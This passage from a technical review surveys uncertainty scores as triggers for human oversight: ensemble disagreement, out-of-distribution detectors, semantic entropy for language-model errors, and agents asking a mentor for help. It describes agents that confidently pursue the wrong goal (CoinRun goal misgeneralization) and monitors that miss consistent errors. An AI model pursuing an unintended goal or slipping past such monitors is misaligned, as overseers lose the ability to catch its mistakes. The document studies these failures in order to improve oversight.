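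Part of this decline comes from the design of the test. Larger groups leave fewer predictions to compare, and the epistemic score can't exceed 1 bit with two groups, while with 24 networks it can reach about 3.3 bits, the limit for ten classes. An experiment on an artificial curve avoided this problem by keeping the number of ensembles at ten while their size grew from 1 to 64. The disagreement still fell, as it did when Kirsch replaced the neural networks with random forests, which average many decision trees.

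Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may itself act like an ensemble, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason. As possible support, Kirsch cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks all reach the same predictions whatever their starting weights. Young's linear result suggests that such networks don't always agree, since they behave like linear models and can keep some of their initial differences.

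### A lower score can still rank well

Kirsch tested how width affects the scores by training ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The widest networks had 128 times as many units per hidden layer as the narrowest.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mean epistemic score, digits | Mean epistemic score, clothing | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total |
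|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The epistemic score for clothing fell by half, but the scores still ranked clothing above digits at least as well as before, and the AUROC rose slightly. Scores for digits fell even faster, so the ratio of the clothing average to the digit average rose from about six to more than eleven.

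The level also matters when the measure is used as a trigger. Suppose a team sets a threshold of 0.15 using the narrowest networks, where clothing pictures average 0.228. If they switch to the widest networks and keep that threshold, clothing pictures average only 0.110, and many will pass without review. The team would not see this problem in the accuracy or the AUROC. They could avoid it by resetting the threshold on familiar data each time they change the model, for example so that 5% of familiar inputs exceed it.

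The same experiment shows that a high epistemic score doesn't always mean the input is of a new kind. A set of noisy, ambiguous digits had an average score of 0.183 on the narrowest networks and 0.081 on the widest, not far below the scores for the clothing images.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), Fellaji and Pennerath varied the size of the networks and the amount of training data. They expected larger networks to have higher epistemic scores, since a model with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, but on MNIST the scores fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, scores were especially low for large networks with little data, where the researchers had expected the highest scores. They call this low region the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

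In that region, the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures was below 0.5, so the unfamiliar images tended to get lower scores than the familiar ones. The same reversal occurred for small networks with a lot of data. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data, so the results don't show that size alone makes the score unreliable.

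Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a more favourable account of large models. They compared language models of different sizes and split each model's avoidable error into a part that averaging an ensemble removes and a part that remains. The removable part is close to the epistemic score when the ensemble's members differ only slightly. The remaining part includes the errors that the members share, which don't show up as disagreement.

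Both parts of the avoidable error, the models' disagreement and the error they share, shrank as the models grew, but the shared error shrank faster. In Alibaba's Qwen family, a tenfold increase in size cut disagreement to about 76% of its previous level and shared error to about 53%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. For larger public models, disagreement also ranked passages by estimated avoidable error better than a single model's entropy did. Most of the tests used ordinary web text. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, disagreement was higher but also fell as the models grew.

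### Recovering hidden disagreement

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it may be possible to extract the members. Kirsch took one of the wide digit networks and trained ten masks, each switching off a different part of it. The training favoured masks that differed from one another and still classified the digits well. The ten resulting sub-models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and their epistemic score detected clothing nearly as well as that of an ensemble of narrower networks. However, the original network's ordinary entropy detected clothing better than the total score of its sub-models.

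Kirsch also tried existing image classifiers, which usually average information from different parts of a picture before choosing a class. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each part. For one group of networks, with the largest number of parts, disagreement among these predictions generally separated accurate from inaccurate answers better than the original network's entropy did. However, calibration was worse, and rescaling the networks' confidence removed much of the benefit.

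These results show that one network can supply varied predictions with little extra training, but not that the variation reflects hidden information about the network's limits. Training rewarded the masks for differing, and two parts of a photograph may give different predictions simply because the object appears in only one of them. Kirsch likewise says the experiments don't establish that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

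### Is uncertainty the wrong thing to measure?

Li and colleagues argue that better uncertainty estimates would not solve the problem, because uncertainty about a label differs from uncertainty about whether an input is familiar. They found that networks were much more uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several valid labels, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, than about other familiar photographs. Uncertainty distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about striped textures, which belonged to no known class, as about familiar images.

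They also argue that with unlimited familiar data, belief about the model's parameters would narrow to a point and the epistemic score would fall to zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. In one test, they used a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that recognised aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection of unfamiliar images got worse as training data increased.

Young's hidden-bit problem limits this argument, because in that problem unlimited data from one region never lowers the ideal epistemic score in the other region. The score falls to zero everywhere only if familiar data determine the model's behaviour on every input, as they can when only one layer, of fixed size, is trained. The argument is therefore stronger against the approximations people use than against ideal epistemic uncertainty.

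Another reply is that an overseer may not need to detect unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Li and colleagues agree that people often want a model to cope with changes such as noise or a different hospital's images, not just flag them. In these cases, uncertainty about the label is closer to what the overseer needs. This reply doesn't apply to inputs from new classes, because every label the classifier can give them is wrong.

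Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. But the corrected tests also support part of Li and colleagues' criticism. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs could identify them from the networks' internal responses, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without those labels did worse, even though the information was present in the responses.

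Training a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs can make it less confident on other unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, which also lowered their confidence on several other kinds of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that a similar method, using real photographs as the unfamiliar examples, improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. Li and colleagues also tried adding an "unfamiliar" class. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unfamiliar examples, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

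### Distance and density scores

Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples, whatever label the model gives it. Hein and colleagues proved that the outputs of some classifiers also depend on this distance by design. For example, a radial basis function network scores each class by adding up contributions from the training examples, and each contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every class score approaches zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

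Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide for images, since shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change that distance greatly. Most methods therefore measure distance between a network's internal features, as the Mahalanobis detector does. These methods can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs share features. In the test with dogs and cats, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, because no distance can separate two groups that the network represents in the same way. Agents can fail for the same reason when their representations omit whatever is new in their surroundings.

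A distance measure can also include too many features. Li and colleagues found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions that improved detection on one unfamiliar set made it worse on others.

Density scores use a model of the inputs themselves and flag those with low probability under it. But the best possible detector also depends on how common an input is in the unfamiliar set, which a density model of familiar inputs can't estimate. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. Flagging numbers with low density under the true familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging larger numbers gives 0.92,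 even though a density model that ranked the numbers this way would be badly wrong. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the density score would still reach 0.86, but flagging larger numbers would give 0.08. A better density model therefore isn't necessarily a better detector, though density is a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

High density also doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. A density score would rate that sequence as the most familiar.

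Since distance and disagreement can fail on different inputs, some researchers combine them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027 when they were random. Giving equal weight to disagreement and a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better overall than using disagreement alone.

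*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that detectors of unfamiliar inputs caught some harmful behaviour by language models that guard models, classifiers trained to recognise such behaviour, had missed. Combining the detectors with guard models worked better than using larger guard models.

A combination that works on one model may need retesting on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods across 56 image classifiers trained in different ways. More than 20% of the variation in detection performance came from interactions between method and model, and training that improved accuracy sometimes made detection worse.

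## Tests on language models: wrong answers, ambiguous questions and consistent errors

Semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, is the most widely used entropy score for language models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested it on six language models.

### Entropy over meanings

The method asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main tests), using random sampling so that the answers can differ. A second program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the method computes the entropy over the groups.

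Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Six of them mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy over wordings is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

If all ten answers meant Canberra but each was worded differently, the semantic entropy would be zero, while the entropy over wordings would still be 3.32 bits. This version of semantic entropy only counts answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed about equally well.

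Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect *confabulations*, wrong and arbitrary answers that may change the next time the model is asked. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets.

| Score | Average AUROC for wrong answers |
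|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, which is the situation an overseer most needs to handle. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, but it depends on how the program groups answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the program counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

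Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the score from a model's internal activations, without repeated sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) skips the comparison of meanings and computes the entropy of five final answers, each a number, a letter or a pass/fail result. The AUROC for wrong answers was 0.64 on GPT-4o, 0.75 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 on GPT-4o mini and 0.80 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, because the test had only 130 prompts per model and GPT-4o made few mistakes.

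With only five samples, a score of zero is weak evidence that the model is certain. A model that gives its most common answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all five samples, and so score zero, about a third of the time.

### Repeated samples are not repeated models

Sampling ten answers from one language model shows how spread out its prediction is, but not whether a different prediction would have been equally plausible. A single deployed model, like a single image classifier, has no second-order distribution over possible predictions. Its epistemic score is therefore zero by construction, and semantic entropy is a score of total uncertainty.

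According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), researchers have not agreed on a framework for uncertainty in generative language models. Most methods are heuristics for guessing whether an answer is correct, although their unstated aim is usually to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Training several large language models costs too much for most users, and companies often don't release the weights needed to make variants. Researchers have therefore tried substitutes for an ensemble, such as asking models from different companies the same question, or asking one model reworded or clarified versions of it. *Iterative prompting* adds a possible answer to the prompt and asks again, on the theory that a wrong suggestion should not change the output of a model that has learned the answer. Another substitute is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict the model's error from its internal activations.

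### Why entropy works when one answer is right

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods against an estimate of the true distribution of answers. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over the meanings of possible answers and $p$ the model's prediction. Expected log loss is again the true entropy, $H(p^*)$, plus the gap between the truth and the prediction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$. Tomov and colleagues call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and measure both in nats.

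If only one answer is right, the true entropy is zero and the gap is $-\ln p(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the right answer. High entropy then guarantees a large gap. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.04 nats, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 50%. The gap is therefore at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

The guarantee for low entropy is weaker, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. But each confident error adds a large loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss and $\gamma$ the lowest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$. Tomov and colleagues prove that

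$$P\big(\text{gap} \le -\ln\gamma \,\big|\, H(p)\le\delta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\; P(H(p)\le\delta)} .$$

For example, an entropy of at most 0.20 nats means the top answer has a probability of at least 95%. If the average loss is 0.3 nats and 60% of predictions have an entropy this low, at least 83% of those predictions have a gap of no more than 0.05 nats. Up to 17% of them could still be confident errors. The average loss also has to be measured on the same kind of question. On unfamiliar questions it may be much higher, and the guarantee may then be almost uninformative.

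The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Their epistemic score, mutual information, can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when only one answer is right, a high score also implies a large gap.

### Why it fails when several answers are right

These guarantees no longer hold if a question can have several right answers. For any prediction $p$, the gap is zero if the true distribution equals $p$. If only the answer with the lowest probability under $p$ is right, the gap is $-\ln(\min_i p_i)$, which is at least $\ln K$ for $K$ possible answers. A score that depends only on $p$ has the same value in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

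One of the test questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. Suppose a model answers "heat" with probability 0.35, "fuel" with 0.36 and "oxygen" with 0.29. The entropy is 1.09 nats whatever the right answer is, but the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones is zero if the two match and $-\ln 0.29$, or 1.24 nats, if only "oxygen" is right.

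Mutual information has the same weakness. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their epistemic score is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. But if the three answers are in fact equally common, the average of the models' predictions is exactly right.

The proof shows that an overseer can't always determine from the prediction alone whether a model is out of its depth, but entropy can still be useful on average. If most questions a system receives have one right answer, high entropy is evidence of error, and the strength of that evidence depends on the mix of questions.

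To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues rewrote questions from two existing collections so that each asks for one answer. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each answer appears together with the question's keyword in English Wikipedia, and a language model checked that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. They compared these with 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which they treated as having one right answer each.

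The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each figure below is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger gap, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranges show how the figure varies across models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
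| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes of activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Across all the methods tested, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA\*. Mutual information across models was among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA\*. The drop was smaller on AmbigQA\*, where many questions have one answer that is far more common than the rest.

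The contrast was sharper in larger models. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the ranking score of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the right answers and guesses widely, so its entropy and its gap are both high, while a large model knows more of the answers and more of its entropy reflects real variety among them.

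### A large gap is not always a wrong answer

If a model answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" every time, its entropy is zero. Its gap is about 2.2 nats as Tomov and colleagues calculate it, because they assign a probability of 0.01 to right answers that the model never gives. By their definition, the model has high epistemic uncertainty that is not reflected in its entropy. But all its answers are correct, so an overseer would have no reason to step in.

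The near-chance results therefore show that the scores don't track how well a model reproduces the distribution of right answers. They are less direct evidence about whether the scores can flag wrong answers to ambiguous questions. They also suggest that false alarms would be a problem in practice. A model that alternates among three right answers gets a high score, so a trigger based on the score would send the case to a person who could add nothing.

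Another difficulty is that a model's answers can differ from the Wikipedia counts without any obvious gap in its knowledge. Asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, for example, a model might answer Elsa and Anna equally often, whereas the counts give Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. Tomov and colleagues chose frequencies because an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce its training text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the Wikipedia proportions.

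Some counts are also small, and noise in the estimated truth would pull any ranking score towards 0.5. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the counts, the score for semantic entropy on MAQA\* fell from 0.55 to as low as 0.50 for one model. They take this as confirmation, but counting errors may already have lowered the original score. Counts from two other large text collections provide a better check, and they gave nearly the same result, 0.53 and 0.55.

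Results in *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original question set, were less pessimistic. They suggested that models rank valid answers internally, which makes their probabilities less sensitive to how many valid answers exist. On mathematical and common-sense reasoning, however, the models became overconfident after giving their first answer, and the uncertainty scores became less reliable.

### Comparing models from different companies

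A model that repeats one wrong answer has no semantic entropy, but a different model may give a different answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* turns this into a score based on how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Its epistemic score is

$$\text{average similarity among the model's own answers} \;-\; \text{average similarity to other models' answers}.$$

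If a model gives the same answer every time, the first average, which is the similarity among its own answers, is 1. If other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the epistemic score is 0.7. The aleatoric score is 1 minus the first average, so it is 0 here. Adding the two scores cancels the first average, so the total is 1 minus the model's average similarity to the other models.

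The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where the model was most consistent, the wrong ones had significantly higher epistemic scores than the right ones. When each method used ten sampled answers per question, the total score was better on average than the aleatoric score at detecting errors on every task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC was 0.15 higher.

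They also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding cross-model disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cross-model disagreement therefore catches some confident errors that repeated sampling misses. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the combined score was still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

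Disagreement worked less well by itself. When the models answered only the 80% of TriviaQA questions with the lowest uncertainty scores, accuracy was 69.0% with the aleatoric score, 61.8% with the epistemic score and 70.2% with the total. Disagreement also helped less where many different answers were acceptable, as in summarising an article. This fits the result on MAQA\*, where models could disagree because each had picked a different right answer.

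The choice of models matters too. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) made each ensemble by fine-tuning one model five times with LoRA modules. On TriviaQA, disagreement among the five copies detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.50, for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Tomov and colleagues had scored at least 0.85 on TriviaQA with three separately developed models, though they measured the gap rather than wrong answers. The contrast is still what one would expect if copies of the same model share its mistakes.

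### Rewording and clarifying the question

Taparia and colleagues also kept the model fixed and reworded each question in five ways without changing its meaning. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the resulting answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3 and 0.76 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.73 and 0.64 when they resampled answers to the original wording. For Gemma 3, the larger model, rewording exposed errors that repeated sampling had missed.

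On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both methods did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.53. But Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, which is a crude way to mark arithmetic. Arana and colleagues compared the final numbers instead and got an AUROC of 0.68 on GSM8K problems, though they tested different models.

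*Clarification ensembles* change the meaning on purpose. A language model writes several more precise versions of the question, and the target model answers each one several times. Let $C$ be the clarification. The familiar identity becomes

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid C)\big] + I(Y;C),$$

but the labels on the two terms swap. Mutual information now measures ambiguity in the question, so it becomes the aleatoric score. The average entropy that remains after clarification becomes the epistemic score.

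Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" The model always answers the New York Yankees when asked which team and Yogi Berra when asked which player. With equal numbers of each answer, the pooled entropy is 1 bit, and all of it is ambiguity because the model's answer doesn't vary once the question is clear. If the model were instead asked only about teams and split its answers evenly between two of them under every rewording, the pooled entropy would again be 1 bit, but all of it would count as ignorance. Semantic entropy can't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for a clarifying question and the second for someone who knows baseball.

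Clarification helps only when the ambiguity lies in the wording. The fire-triangle question is clear but still has three right answers. A model that alternates among them would get a high epistemic score under this method, as one would expect from the proof by Tomov and colleagues.

Walha and colleagues also replace the all-or-nothing grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. They put the similarities between all pairs of $n$ answers in a matrix, divide it by $n$ and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. This *von Neumann entropy* is zero if all the answers are identical and $\ln n$ if they are completely dissimilar. The table gives AUROCs for telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones in AmbigQA, a collection of real questions, and AmbigInst, a collection of artificial instructions.

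| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification with grouped answers | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Clarification with von Neumann entropy | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The method was much better on the artificial instructions than on the real questions. Its total score also detected wrong answers on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy did. For Phi-4, the total score had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy. But the method could use up to 100 answers per question while semantic entropy used ten, so the extra samples may explain some of the gain. Walha and colleagues tested the aleatoric and total scores but not the epistemic score separately.

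GPT-4o generated the clarifications in those tests. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) used the same decomposition with smaller models that generated their own clarifications, and the aleatoric score detected labelled ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63. If a model misses some of a question's possible readings, its clarifications won't cover them.

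### Right on average, wrong for a group

The proof about ambiguous questions applies to scores computed from predictions alone. Someone who also has a record of which answers were right can learn more. The usual check is *calibration*, which measures whether a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A calibrated model can still mislead its users. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on two equally large groups of questions, and is right on 95% of the first and 65% of the second. It is right on 80% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

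*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops ways to estimate this hidden error, called *grouping loss*. Under squared error, it is the variance of the true chance of being right among cases with the same confidence. Here it is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

They found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions with inherently uncertain outcomes, though less in larger models and instruction-tuned ones. With grouping loss, a system that should act only on answers with at least a 70% chance of being right would wrongly act on the second group above. A confidence threshold can't prevent this, because the model reports 80% confidence for both groups. They also estimated how much worse each decision would be than one based on the true probabilities, and used this to decide when to pass a case to a stronger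 model. The resulting system was more accurate and cheaper than competing approaches.

Such estimates need recorded outcomes from similar cases, so they can show that a model is overconfident about a known group of cases but not about an entirely new kind of question.

### What post-training does to entropy

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. This second stage, *post-training*, can reduce the variety that entropy scores depend on. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of their instruction-tuned models fell to about zero on most questions, including those with several right answers. On average, these models' predictions were also further from the truth than those of the base models, which had only the first stage of training.

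| Ranking score on TriviaQA | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information across the three | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy got worse for two models and slightly better for the third. Disagreement across the models remained effective, and probes of the internal activations improved for all three. This suggests that some information about errors remains after post-training even when the sampled answers no longer show it.

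However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Each model used its own default sampling settings, which differ between versions. Settings that favour the most likely words would lower the entropy even if training had changed nothing. The prompts also differed, with the base models seeing example questions and answers and the tuned models receiving a one-line instruction. Post-training doesn't always ruin the score either, since Farquhar and colleagues got their AUROCs of about 0.79 from chat and instruction-tuned models.

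Melo and colleagues found lower grouping loss after instruction tuning, which is compatible with this collapse. Grouping loss measures how much accuracy varies among answers with the same stated confidence, whereas the gap also penalises a model for leaving out right answers, so tuning can improve grouping loss while making the gap worse. As with wider image networks, a team would have to reset its threshold after each round of post-training.

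### Errors that appear in every sample

Taparia and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. It consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the right answer is *The Kentuckian*. When every sample repeats the same error, the semantic entropy is zero, and drawing more samples doesn't change it. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from the method's scope. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

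Consistent errors are not rare. Taparia and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by how much the model's answers varied under rewording and under resampling. The model got 17% of questions wrong in the group that was lowest on both measures, and 83% wrong in the group that was highest on both. The scores therefore help predict errors, but a trigger based on them would let through about one wrong answer for every five right ones in the lowest group.

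Azizi measured how often the right answer is missing from all of a model's samples. Each model gave 50 answers per question, ten for each of five clarifications. For Qwen3-8B, the right answer appeared at least once for 81% of the TriviaQA test questions but only 37% of those from SimpleQA. For Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, the SimpleQA figure was also about 37%.

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B seems to have often repeated the same few wrong answers. Azizi built sets of candidate answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and for this model they averaged fewer than two distinct answers. The absence of a right answer wouldn't show this repetition by itself, since the model could have made 50 different mistakes. The grouping may have merged some similar answers, though, such as two nearby dates.

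Different models also tend to miss the same questions. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question whether one model's samples would contain the right answer. The classifier worked almost as well for another model, with an average AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.80 for the original. It had seen these questions in training, so the result may not hold for new topics. Disagreement between models can still help when both miss the same question, but only if their wrong answers differ.

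Detectors trained on labelled mistakes don't depend on the answers varying. In Azizi's tests, a learned detector scored an AUROC of 0.78 at recognising when the right answer was missing from the samples, compared with 0.70 for the clarification-based epistemic score. It abstained on 46% of the questions, and the right answer was missing for 57% of those. But the trained classifier in the *Nature* tests was less accurate on questions from a new dataset, so a detector of this kind needs testing on questions unlike its training examples before an overseer relies on it for unfamiliar ones.

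## Experiments with agents that can ask for help in a changed environment

The experiments described so far mostly measured how well a score ranks cases after the fact. With an agent, researchers can use the score to decide when the agent asks for help. Whenever the score crosses a threshold, someone else chooses the agent's next action, and the researchers can see whether the request came in time and whether the help made a difference.

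In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step its network gives every action a probability, and the agent picks one. The entropy of these probabilities is an obvious trigger for asking for help, since it is high when the probability is spread across several actions. The probabilities usually come from a single network, so their entropy is a total score.

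### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

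Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward during training, so training did not favor the first. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall at the end of a level, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

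The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, where the agent no longer knows how to act. An entropy trigger may detect a capability failure, because an agent facing an obstacle it has never learned to cross may spread its probability over several moves. The trigger can miss an agent that is heading for the wrong place, since action entropy measures uncertainty about the next action, not the goal, and such an agent can be sure of every move.

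### Five triggers and an expert on call

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could correct the CoinRun failure. They trained a weak agent with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins. Each time the weak agent's trigger fired, the expert chose one action and then handed back control. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

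The five triggers used different summaries of the weak agent's action probabilities:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the network's raw score for its top-scoring action
- the probability of the action that the agent picked
- the raw score of the action that the agent picked
- the entropy of all the action probabilities

The researchers set the thresholds on the training levels, for example at an entropy value that 20% of the steps in those levels exceeded. In the changed levels, a threshold like this led the agent to ask for help on very close to 20% of steps. The entropy scores were therefore about as high overall as in training, and a supervisor who watched only the rate of requests would have seen no sign of the change.

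All five triggers gave better results than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But when Trinh and colleagues looked at individual runs, they found that the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of a level. In training, reaching the end had always brought the reward and finished the level, so being at the wall with no coin there was new to the agent.

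Late requests could still help in this game because an agent that misses the coin can go back, and the reward is 10 whenever it reaches the coin before time runs out. If a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent mixes the wrong chemicals, asking for help afterward would be much less useful.

Trinh and colleagues also tried *random asking*, in which the agent asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. When the agent got help on the same share of steps, random asking did significantly better than all five triggers. They suspect this is because random asking spreads requests over the whole level, so the expert can guide the agent before it passes the coin.

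### Why random asking is a necessary comparison

Help from a stronger agent improves results even when it comes at arbitrary times. Suppose a weak agent completes 40% of its tasks and a strong one completes 80%. If half the tasks, chosen at random, go to the strong agent, the expected success rate is 60%. A study that reports only a rise from 40% to 60% therefore can't show that its trigger for requesting help works better than chance.

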